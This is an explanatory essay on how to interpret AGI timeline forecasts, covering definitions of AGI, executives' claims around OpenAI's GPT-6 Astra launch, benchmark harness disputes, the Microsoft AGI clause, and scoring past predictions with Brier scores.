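# Reading AGI timelines from what AI developers say and how they compete

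## What is being forecast and who is making claims

AI timelines are forecasts of when artificial intelligence will reach a given level of ability, such as artificial general intelligence (AGI). On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, closed the press briefing for the company's GPT-6 Astra model with the words "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI. Days earlier OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had dismissed AGI on a podcast as an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Hermes (2026) in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*. That is a personal blog and a thin source, but the quotation fits Altman's complaint to CNBC a year before that AGI was "not a super useful term", which Tech Trenches recalls in the newsletter article *OpenAI Changed the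 AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*. Forecasters who did not sell AI models disagreed at least as much. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's June survey, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, put AGI at about 2050. In November Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expected AI to make human AI researchers dispensable in 2027.

Some of that spread is disagreement about the future, but a good deal of it comes from people using "AGI" to mean different events or quoting different parts of a forecast.

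### What a timeline is

A timeline is a probability distribution over the date at which a defined milestone arrives. People usually quote only its median, the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is as likely as not, but forecasts with the same median can differ widely on earlier dates. Suppose Ana gives AGI a 14% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 50% chance by the end of 2035, while Carl gives it 2% and 50% for the same dates. A journalist would report that both expect AGI in 2035, even though Ana thinks arrival by the end of 2028 is seven times as likely as Carl does. Anyone who has to be ready by 2028 needs the probability for that date, not the median.

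Real timelines also have long tails. Eli Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group best known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025), he gave a 10% chance that coding would be fully automated by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 90% date is more than fifty years after the median, compared with five years between the 10% date and the median. This lopsidedness is normal, because the milestone can't arrive earlier than now but could take longer than expected for many reasons.

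Someone can reject a company's date for AGI without thinking AGI is remote. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of that at around 6%. A forecaster can agree with that estimate and still have a median in the early 2030s, as Lifland's numbers show.

A forecast's conditions matter as much as its percentiles. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead announced in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates would from then on assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. They admitted that they had been unclear about this before, and that some of them had assumed it all along while their published materials implied the opposite. A reader who expects a serious slowdown would therefore need to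 move these dates later before using them.

The 2050 figure is also conditional. It comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a three-year project that tracks the forecasts of computer scientists, economists and others. The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel for the chance that, before 2100, more than half of its members would agree that AGI exists, and then for the year in which that would happen if it happened at all. The 2050 figure therefore leaves out whatever probability the experts put on AGI not arriving this century, and the median would be later if that probability were included. The question is also about when experts agree that AGI exists, which could be years after it is built. The 2050 and 2027 figures therefore answer different questions, even if both use the same definition of AGI.

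### What is supposed to arrive

Definitions of AGI commonly describe AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this definition requires a system to be capable across many kinds of work and to do that work without a person directing each step.

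Other people use "AGI" for something that already exists. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, separates how general a system is from how intelligent it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues on that basis that AGI came with language models, and he and Peter Norvig declared in a 2023 essay that it had arrived. Joscha Bach, an early adopter of the term among researchers, thinks it still hasn't, because a truly intelligent system would not need to read the entire internet to learn what it knows. Agüera y Arcas and Bach could agree on every fact about today's models and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

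Even detailed criteria can be a poor test of AGI. The forecasting site Metaculus has a long-standing question on AGI with detailed criteria, which 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds both too strict and too loose. A machine able to do most office jobs might fail because the criteria include robotics, which lags behind other areas of AI. A machine might also pass without being able to complete long projects or produce new scientific insights, since the criteria cover neither.

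The choice of definition can shift a date by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median was 2047 for unaided machines outperforming humans at every possible task, and 2116 for all human occupations becoming fully automatable. Seemingly, a machine that can do every task can do every job, so the 69-year gap can hardly reflect a considered view about technology. The answers also shifted depending on whether respondents were asked for the probability of arrival by a given year or the year matching a given probability. This is a fairly strong reason to distrust the survey as a forecast, and a reason to be wary of any AGI date quoted without the question that produced it.

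Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. Ajeya Cotra used that milestone in a 2020 report, which gave a median forecast of 2050. The definition depends on AI's effects, so a system doesn't count until people have put it to use.

The AI Futures Project has largely abandoned "AGI" in favour of narrower milestones, two of which are central to current debates. An automated coder, as Lifland and colleagues defined it in August, is an AI for which the leading developer would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) extends this idea to research as a whole, so that a developer would rather lose all its human researchers than its automated ones. The difference between them is research taste, the forecasters' term for skill at setting directions, choosing experiments and learning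 from the results. The group also tracks a top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI), which is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Recursive self-improvement links these milestones. In this process, AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which then do the same. The blogger Zvi concedes in *Quickly, There's No Time* that it has no single starting moment, but he thinks it useful to speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest, with people less and less involved.

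Nobody knows how far apart the milestones lie. An automated coder speeds up the writing of experiments, but the supply of chips still limits how many a developer can run. If research taste comes slowly, years could pass between automated coding and automated research. At the end of 2025, Lifland, whom most experts would consider bullish, estimated a 30% chance that a superintelligence, far better than the best humans at nearly everything, would follow an automated coder within one year, and a 60% chance that it would follow within three. That leaves a 40% chance of a longer gap. Transformative effects could take longer still, since factories, hospitals and regulators don't necessarily speed up when a laboratory does.

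This partly reconciles 2027 with 2050, because a company could have automated its own research while most of an expert panel still declined to say that AGI existed. But if automated research leads quickly to machines that outdo experts at everything, as Zvi and the AI Futures Project expect, a panel would not take two decades to recognize AGI. The two camps also disagree about how fast AI progress would accelerate itself, and clearer definitions won't resolve that.

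### The developers and two yardsticks

Most of the claims come from five companies that train the most capable models: OpenAI (the GPT models and ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Meta (Muse) and xAI (Grok). They release models in quick succession. Fried counted updates from Anthropic, Meta and Google in the week OpenAI launched Astra. Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Kimi compete on price, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI claims GPT-6 Astra is an ethereal 'Alien Mind' with AGI-like qualities*.

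Outsiders rely on two measures to compare these models over time. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks into one score per model. In August 2026, the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* put the frontier at 161 points, rising by about 15 a year.

The time horizon, a measure from the evaluation organisation METR, is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is measured by how long a skilled person needs for the task. The unit is easy to understand, but the AI Futures Project doubts whether any finite horizon corresponds to an automated coder, and long tasks are very expensive for METR to build and to time people doing.

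### How far a statement should move a forecast

Suppose that only one in five pizzerias in a strange town is any good. A visitor passes one with a sign in the window: "Best pizza in town". Perhaps 90% of good pizzerias would put up such a sign, and 85% of bad ones. The likelihood ratio is the first number divided by the second, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true over its probability if the hypothesis is false. Here it comes to about 1.06. To use it, multiply it by the odds held beforehand:

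odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The odds of a good pizza were 1:4 before the sign, which raises the chance from 20% to about 21%. There might also be a queue of locals outside on a wet Tuesday, which one would see at 60% of good pizzerias and 10% of bad ones. Such a queue is six times as likely at a good pizzeria, so without counting the sign, it raises the odds from 1:4 to 6:4, a 60% chance.

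A pizzeria owner may believe every word of the sign praising his pizza, but the sign is almost no evidence of quality if the owners of bad pizzerias believe theirs too. The same applies when an executive announces that AGI is two years away. Whether the executive is lying matters less than how likely he would be to say it if AGI were *not* two years away.

A ratio also needs a definite hypothesis, and people tend to use developers' statements to answer at least three questions: when a given milestone will arrive, how fast progress is going now, and which company will get there first. A statement can be strong evidence on one and worthless on another. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies* recounts that in early September OpenAI called Astra "the world's most intelligent and aligned model", days after Anthropic had said that its Fable 5.1 "sets a new standard"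 for coding and knowledge work. Both claims are about which company leads, and that doesn't establish how close AGI is, since a company could be far ahead with AGI twenty years off or slightly behind with AGI due next spring.

The speed of progress and the date of arrival are easier to confuse. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Turning a speed into a date requires a view on how much progress is still needed and whether the speed will hold, and METR measured neither. Lifland and colleagues wrote a post in response, in which different methods put the central date for a SAR between February 2027 and mid-2028.

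People who follow the field disagree most about how much weight to give developers' claims. Some think insiders know best because they use the models first and see their own research speed up. In November, Zvi asked his readers why they had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI had been telling them for months. Others think the claims are marketing and that developers would make them whether or not they were true. Siegler (2026) takes roughly this view in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, and The Economist partly shared it when it wrote that some of the grandest claims may come "with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). A third group trusts only measurements, and only for what they measure. Astra nearly completed ARC Prize's game-like test in one of two set-ups, but ARC Prize said, according to Business Standard, that the result did not prove AGI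 because the games are closed and rule-bound, unlike the world.

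## Working out what a statement claims

Some statements about AGI are definite enough to check, and others are too vague to be proved wrong. A builder who promises to finish a kitchen by Friday will be either right or wrong on Friday, but nobody can ever prove him wrong if he says only that the kitchen is "basically there". It's worth finding out early which kind of statement one has, because a likelihood ratio is no use without a definite hypothesis.

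Working out what a statement claims starts with finding the speaker's exact words in the original interview or post, along with the question that prompted them. An analyst can then record who was speaking and on whose behalf, which milestone they meant and how they defined it. A full record also includes when they expect the milestone, with what probability and on what conditions, and whether they meant a system inside the company or one that the public can use. Most speakers leave out several of these details. It helps to record which ones are missing, because journalists and readers tend to fill the gaps with their own assumptions.

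In the first week of September 2026, Brockman, Altman and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, made widely quoted remarks about AGI that committed them to less than the headlines suggested. Nvidia makes the chips that OpenAI used to train Astra.

### What the three executives said

Brockman said his most quoted sentence, "I do think we're there", at the launch briefing on 3 September. A journalist had asked him outright whether he thought OpenAI had reached AGI, according to ynet's *OpenAI חשפה את GPT-6 וטוענת*. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) links the sentence to Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, which doesn't contain it. In TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived*, the sentence begins "For me personally", and Brockman goes on to call it "not unreasonable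 to feel" that the AGI era has begun. The Washington Post reported, and The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) repeated, that he also left it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualified.

Brockman was more cautious in a longer interview with Stratechery before the launch. He said that "in some ways" we were now in the AGI era, and that the model to cross "most people's AGI threshold" might have been the previous one, or might be Astra or the next one.

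Brockman's statement leaves most of the form blank. He was speaking for himself. Business Standard found no formal claim of AGI in OpenAI's launch materials, and Blick's *OpenAI spuckt grosse Töne* reports that he dodged the question when a journalist asked whether the company had now officially declared it. He said that AGI was not a sharp threshold that anyone could measure mathematically, and he described it to the Financial Times as closer to a mission, almost a spiritual idea. He gave no definition and no probability, and his date covers three generations of models. His claim is roughly that some people, using whatever definition they like, would now say that AGI exists. That is certainly true, but it was already true before Astra, since Agüera y Arcas and Norvig said in 2023 that AGI existed.

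A more generous reading is that Brockman had the same private standard in mind throughout, and the models improved enough to meet it. In the spring of 2026 he said that text models were "going to go to AGI" in Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, and by September he was using the present tense. If this reading is right, someone who sees OpenAI's models before almost anyone else thinks they passed an important threshold within about half a year, which is worth knowing. But he never said what the standard was, so nobody can check whether it stayed the same.

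Huang's remark is easier to pin down because he made it in a post on X, which Kanchwala reproduced in full in *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Besides declaring that "AGI has arrived" and congratulating OpenAI, Huang wrote about how quickly ChatGPT had led to Astra, how much Nvidia hardware had gone into it and how much more was coming. He didn't define AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, replied within hours that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester considered this complaint fair in *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*.

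The same post shows why it helps to look up the original. Huang wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "~100K+ NVIDIA Grace Blackwell NVLink72". Kanchwala paraphrased this as more than 100,000 NVLink72 systems. Each system contains 72 GPUs, the chips that do the training, so the paraphrase would mean Astra was trained on more than seven million GPUs. OpenAI's own figure, which Fried reported from the launch, was "more than 100,000 GPUs".

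Altman's remark came first, in a podcast interview that Sources' *Trailer* had announced for 1 September, two days before the launch. Only paying subscribers can hear the full interview, *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, so most people know it from short quotations. The fullest version of the AGI remark is in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, apparently an Argentine sports site's copy of a Guardian report. Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" at best, then added, "I was going to say it's like an irrelevant marketing term."

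Altman's view was close to Brockman's, although this remark alone sounds like a rebuke to him. In the same interview, Information Age reported, Altman said AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that many people would look at current models and conclude it had arrived. Brockman said much the same two days later. Neither defined AGI, and both thought many people would already use the word. They disagreed about whether this mattered. Altman thought declaring AGI would have no significance, whereas Brockman closed a press briefing by doing so.

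Altman also made a prediction about the end of 2026 in an August interview with TIME (Heath, 2026, *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*). It concerned a system inside OpenAI, so it can't be checked by testing the public version of ChatGPT. Internal and public systems can differ a lot. Within days of the Astra launch, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. An internal model more capable than Astra had produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. The AGI Society rightly concludes that the proof, if it holds up, is evidence about what OpenAI is developing and not about whether Astra is AGI.

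### Checking Astra against published definitions

If the speaker won't define AGI, a listener can still test the claim against definitions from other people or from the speaker's own company. OpenAI has several. Besides the Charter's standard of autonomy and economically valuable work, it has described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". In July 2024 it also showed its employees a scale of five levels: chatbots, human-level problem solving, agents that can take actions, AI that aids invention, and AI that does the work of an entire organisation. Fortune (2024) noted that the scale doesn't mention AGI, so OpenAI could in principle announce it at level 4, level 5 or some later level.

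Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told Information Age what was wrong with the first two definitions. Which work counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what societies choose to reward, so a system could qualify in one decade and not in the next without changing. "Generally smarter than humans" is worse, since it doesn't specify which humans, at which tasks, or with which tools.

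The Charter's definition is the easiest of OpenAI's definitions to test, and Astra's published results don't show that it passes. The definition's first requirement is autonomy. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and needed about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7% and 75 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a set of realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can automate a workflow of many steps. These are large steps towards doing a job without supervision, but a model that completes only about two in five workflows would still need a lot of supervision.

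None of those percentages compares Astra with people doing the same work, so they don't show whether it outperforms humans. OpenAI did say that Astra took 2 minutes 51 seconds to complete a job search that would take a person five hours. That is about a hundred times as fast, but on one task that OpenAI picked. Blick noted that the launch included no single figure from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of real occupational tasks, that could settle the matter, and that OpenAI itself supplied most of the performance figures.

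Speed also matters more under some definitions of AGI than others. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who adopted the term before companies did, told Musser that Astra did only things he could do himself, though it did them faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. These limits nearly disqualify Astra under Goertzel's own idea of a thinking machine, but they hardly count against it under the Charter, because an employer will pay for speed.

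The AGI Society tried to avoid choosing a single definition by comparing Astra with many. Its review of 10 September lists tests that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine has to pass for a person in conversation. They include the Nilsson Employment Test, which tests whether a machine could do the jobs people are paid for, and the Wozniak Coffee Test, which requires a robot to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. The review also lists ten tasks chosen by Marcus and Miles Brundage, who said that success on eight would be strong evidence of generality. The Society found that no test is generally accepted and that many had not been tried on Astra. For the imitation game, it could cite only results from earlier GPT models.

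So the review shows only that most of the evidence one would want is missing, not that Astra falls short of AGI. Johnson goes further and thinks Astra hasn't achieved AGI, because the term isn't stable enough for anyone to judge that it has. This seems too strong, since a vague word can still have clear cases. If a system did every office job better than every office worker, few people would need a definition to call it AGI.

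Forrester, a market research firm, makes the best case for Huang and Brockman. It agrees that Huang's post sounded more like marketing than measurement, but argues that AGI has arrived in a "barely competent" form. In its view, the independent critics keep making the definition more demanding. Marcus had helped to write an earlier definition of AGI, but after Huang's post he turned to the ten tasks, several of which look more like superintelligence. Musser found the same shift in everyday usage, with many people now using "AGI" to mean something far above human level. Forrester has a point. If "general" only ever meant broad, and "intelligence" only ever meant better than useless, then Astra qualifies. But several earlier models also qualify under that definition, so the claim that AGI has arrived isn't news and shouldn't change anyone's timeline.

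### What the two ARC-AGI-3 scores measure

The most disputed evidence is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3, a test from the ARC Prize Foundation. The test puts an AI agent into a game it has never seen, with no instructions. The agent has to work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then win. Human testers solve essentially all of the games. On launch day Brockman announced on X that the benchmark was "now saturated", meaning that Astra's score left no room for improvement. Astra scored 99.9% in one set-up but 62.7% in another.

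The two set-ups differ in their harness, the software around a model that gives it tasks, tools and memory during a test. ARC Prize's standard harness removes the model's reasoning after every move, so that models from different companies face the same conditions. This is like learning an unfamiliar card game while forgetting, after each turn, why you played the last card. The other harness, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, lets Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

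Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* questions the higher score. It calls the adapter proprietary and closed to rival developers, and reports that independent researchers attribute Astra's record scores to heavy prompt optimisation. The restricted access is a good reason not to compare 99.9% with another company's score on the standard harness. The claim about prompt optimisation is harder to reconcile with the accounts from Business Standard and the AGI Society. Both describe the adapter as preserving Astra's own reasoning, which is different from telling it how to play.

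The 62.7% score is the better one for judging whether OpenAI is ahead of Anthropic or Google, because only the standard harness tests all three companies' models in the same way. The 99.9% score seems the better guide to what an AI system can now do, since people remember what they were thinking a moment ago and a customer who hires an AI agent has no reason to take its memory away.

A similar disagreement came up in the Stratechery interview, where the interviewer suggested that real AGI might need a model that keeps learning after its training. Brockman replied that it was a detail whether memories were stored in the model or in a "scratchpad" of notes, as long as the system behaved like something that learns. ARC-AGI-3 gives him some support, since Astra went from middling to nearly perfect once it could retain its reasoning. But retaining reasoning for the length of a game is much easier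 than learning a job over several months, which the test doesn't cover.

Astra was also efficient. It needed fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average, so it wasn't winning by trying everything. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, called it the best model the foundation had ever tested and "a meaningful step change", but ARC Prize wrote that it was "not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that the test measures how well a system adapts to new problems, which is only part of intelligence. He was confident that someone could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't.

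### The AGI clause in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft

For several years OpenAI could not have used the term "AGI" so casually. Microsoft, its largest backer, had a licence to its technology, but the licence did not cover AGI, and OpenAI's board had the right to decide when AGI had been reached. If the board had announced in 2023 that "we're there", Microsoft would have had no licence to that system.

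A contract needs a more precise definition of AGI than a mission statement does. In December 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to define AGI as a system capable of generating about $100 billion in profits. Profit is easier to measure than the criterion in OpenAI's Charter, but it has very little to do with intelligence. A machine that cured most cancers but was sold at cost would not qualify, while a mediocre one might if it sold well enough.

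In October 2025 the companies rewrote the agreement to require an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including any that came after AGI, so a declaration could no longer end its access to them. But the panel's confirmation of AGI would still have ended OpenAI's obligation to share revenue with Microsoft and, if it came before 2030, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods.

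By September 2026 the clause seems to have gone. Stratechery's interviewer told Brockman that the definition of AGI was "finally, I think, out of your Microsoft agreement", and Brockman didn't correct him. The evidence is thin, but it fits with how freely Brockman talked. Under the 2025 terms, a panel of experts would have had to accept a formal declaration of AGI, which isn't required for a remark at a press briefing. Anyone comparing what OpenAI's leaders say about AGI now with what they said two or three years ago should remember that the word used to have legal consequences.

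### Four statements on common terms

The same form works for forecasts. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives better than even odds that "minimal AGI" will exist before 2028, by which he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company and whose own dates have shifted, uses a stricter definition. Legg's definition has no official test either, but it excludes some systems. If Walsh is right about the eight-year-old, Astra is not minimal AGI, however much economically valuable work it does.

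Because Legg gives a probability, we can calculate how much the outcome should count for or against him. Suppose "better than even" means 55%, and a sceptic gives the same event 5%. If minimal AGI arrives in time, the likelihood ratio is 55 to 5, or 11 to 1 in Legg's favour. If it doesn't, the ratio is 95 to 45, or about 2 to 1 in the sceptic's favour. A miss would be a reason to trust Legg somewhat less, but it wouldn't refute him, because he allowed for it.

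Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defines the milestone much more specifically. His "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can use a computer as a remote worker would, and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. But his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* says it could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further off, a claim that no arrival date would contradict. Anthropic's official prediction is bolder. It puts the same milestone by early 2027, so it will be clearly right or wrong within months.

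Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, posted on X on 22 November that "Superintelligence is arriving", after an Anthropic researcher claimed to have used Claude to help prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Anews added its own definition of superintelligence rather than quoting one from Wang. He wrote that how humanity acts "over the next year" will matter a great deal, so the year refers to human action and not to when superintelligence will arrive. He also called it "lazy thinking" to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that only safety remains to be solved, so its arrival may depend on conditions he didn't spell out.

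| Speaker | Milestone | Definition given | Date | Probability | Could it be proved wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman, 1 September 2026 | AGI | None; he calls the term "very poorly defined" | "Sort of" here, or "close, at least" | None | **No, too vague** |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | An agent that can do the cognitive things people typically can | Before 2028 | Better than even | Partly: the event can fail to happen, which would count mildly against him |
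| Amodei, January 2026 | "Powerful AI" | Detailed: above Nobel Prize level in most relevant fields, works alone for days or weeks | Possibly in one to two years, possibly much later | None | **No, too vague** about the date, despite the clear milestone |
| Wang, 22 November 2026 | Superintelligence | None in the post as Anews quotes it | "Arriving" | None | **No, too vague** |

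## Checking a speaker's past predictions

A speaker's record helps to estimate how often they make such claims when the claims are false, which is the harder half of a likelihood ratio. *2025 in AI predictions*, a blogger's annual round-up of forecasts, includes two by Elon Musk, the founder of xAI. In 2024 he predicted that AI would "probably be smarter than any single human next year". In 2025 he said that superintelligence might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". Someone who says "next year" every year would presumably say it whether or not it was true, so a third such prediction from Musk should hardly change anyone's estimate of when AGI will arrive.

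Most speakers have made only a few forecasts definite enough to check, so one careless grade can change a whole record.

### How to score a forecast

It's best to write down what would make a prediction correct before looking at what happened. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in March 2025, Amodei said he expected a world "in three to six months" where "AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He didn't say whose code he meant, or whether a script that someone runs once and deletes would count.

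Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* charitably took Amodei's forecast about AI-written code to mean Anthropic's own code, and set out a rule for judging it. The rule covers work that the company's human employees do or might have done, probably measured by what they merge into shared codebases. It excludes the code that models produce in bulk during their own training. A sceptic could object that "the code" meant everybody's code. That disagreement is about the rule, and it's much easier to have than one about whether Amodei is a good forecaster.

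Marking a forecast right or wrong also leaves out how late it was. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), a hobby catalogue of failed forecasts, notes that the computer Deep Blue took the title only in 1997. That took 39 years, nearly four times as long as they had allowed. Using a multiple lets readers compare forecasts that look decades ahead with those that look months ahead.

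If the speaker gave a probability, a scorer can use the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 1. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that in 2025 one of OpenAI's "o-series" reasoning models would solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics. None did, so he scored 0.6², or 0.36. If he had said 95%, he would have scored 0.90.

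The Brier score doesn't measure how late a predicted event happens, so it helps to record the delay alongside the score. For example, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to Navier–Stokes, a Millennium Prize problem, in September 2026. If the proof holds up, McLau's prediction was about nine months too early and wrong about which model would solve it. His Brier score would be the same if the solution had come fifty years later.

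At the same event in March 2025, Amodei said he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent" confident that something very like his "powerful AI" would exist within two to four years. A forecast of 75% will get a Brier score of 0.06 if that happens by March 2029, and 0.56 if it doesn't. This forecast is a better test of his accuracy than his January 2026 essay, which was too vague about the date to be proved wrong.

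### Seven forecasts that have come due

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the twelve forecasts it tracks. The table adds two more from *2025 in AI predictions*, by McLau and Gary Marcus.

| Speaker | Forecast | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2016 | "within five years deep learning is going to do better than radiologists" | 2021 | Missed, if judged by radiologists' jobs |
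| Eliezer Yudkowsky, in a bet | An AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) | 2025 | **Came true** in July 2025 |
| Musk, 2024 | AI "smarter than any single human" | End of 2025 | Missed |
| McLau, 2024 | 60% chance that an o-series model solves a Millennium Prize problem | End of 2025 | Missed |
| Altman | AI agents join the workforce | 2025 | Missed, on a demanding reading of "join" |
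| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of the code | September 2025 | Missed, by up to a year at Anthropic |
| Marcus, 2025 | No system solves more than four of the ten Marcus–Brundage tasks | End of 2025 | **Came true** |

Musk's forecast is hard to grade because he didn't say what AI would be smarter at. *2025 in AI predictions* calls it "mostly false" because AI's abilities were so uneven. He was more careful in 2025, when he defined superintelligence as "smarter than any human at anything". He also said it would arrive by the end of 2026 "for sure", which is a probability of 100%, so he will get the worst possible Brier score if it doesn't.

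Neither of the forecasts that came true was a developer's. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, had bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think scored 35 points out of 42, exactly the cutoff for gold, and OpenAI reported the same score for its own model. The Ledger counts this as a hit but gives no probability. People may bet on an event they think unlikely if the odds are good enough, so the result is weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's judgement than it seems.

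Marcus was also right, and by a wide margin, since AI could perhaps do one of the ten tasks by the deadline. But he made the prediction in 2025 about the end of that year, and sceptical predictions are more likely to be right over a few months than over ten years.

### The share of code written by AI

Amodei's forecast failed badly for the software industry as a whole. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in April 2025 that AI was generating about 30% of his company's code. *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code* (Nolan, 2026) cites a January 2026 study that found AI had written 29% of the Python functions Americans had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub.

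The forecast was more accurate for Anthropic, but still wrong. In October 2025, a month after the deadline, Redwood Research estimated that AI was writing about half of the code the company merged, and about 90% on a minority of teams. Amodei nevertheless told Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether he meant 90% of all the company's code, Amodei said this was true "on many teams", though "not uniformly". Several journalists reported only the "absolutely true" statement.

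Anthropic's later figures don't all measure the same thing. In January 2026 Boris Cherny, who runs its coding tool Claude Code, said AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, while a spokesperson told Nolan it was between 70% and 90%. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* later reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. According to a footnote, the leadership's estimates of "90% or more" include scripts and experimental code, and the 80% figure is cautious, partly because the tracking misses some of Claude's work and partly because some of the remaining lines weren't written by hand either.

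The latest number comes from Anthropic's stock-market flotation filing, which reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of contributions to the codebase in September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) notes that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be a single line or a whole set of changes. Anthropic also concedes that no third party has verified several of its operating metrics. The filing is better evidence than Amodei's remark to Benioff, because a company has more to lose by misstating a number to its regulator than in an interview, but a definition would make it much more useful.

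If the filing is right, Anthropic reached Amodei's 90% no later than 18 months after he predicted it, three times the longest time he had predicted. It may have done so some months earlier, because the May figure was cautious. Redwood had guessed nine to fifteen months in all, which looks roughly right or slightly optimistic.

Redwood also scored Amodei's missed prediction, interpreting it as a 65% chance of success within six months, which would give him a Brier score of 0.42. Redwood hadn't written down its own forecast, but estimated that it would have beaten his by "a little over 1 bit". A one-bit advantage means giving twice the probability to what actually happened. Amodei implicitly gave failure a 35% chance, so Redwood would have given it somewhat more than 70%.

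The penalty is fairly mild, which seems right because Amodei got the date wrong but Claude's share did rise from almost nothing to about half in eight months. Anyone who dismissed his prediction in March 2025 and expected 10% by the autumn was about as far off as he was. A listener who tripled his deadline would have done well.

His failure to admit that the forecast was wrong is more worrying than the miss itself. Redwood also minded it more than the aggressive forecast. Listeners can correct for a forecaster who usually expects events a year too soon, but only if they find out that his forecasts were wrong.

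Even a correct forecast of this kind might be weak evidence about AGI. Redwood guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive once AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company said this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. The filing's average for the following quarter is more than 45 times the 2024 volume. Anthropic may not have calculated the two figures in the same way, but it's hard to believe its engineers became several times more productive in one quarter.

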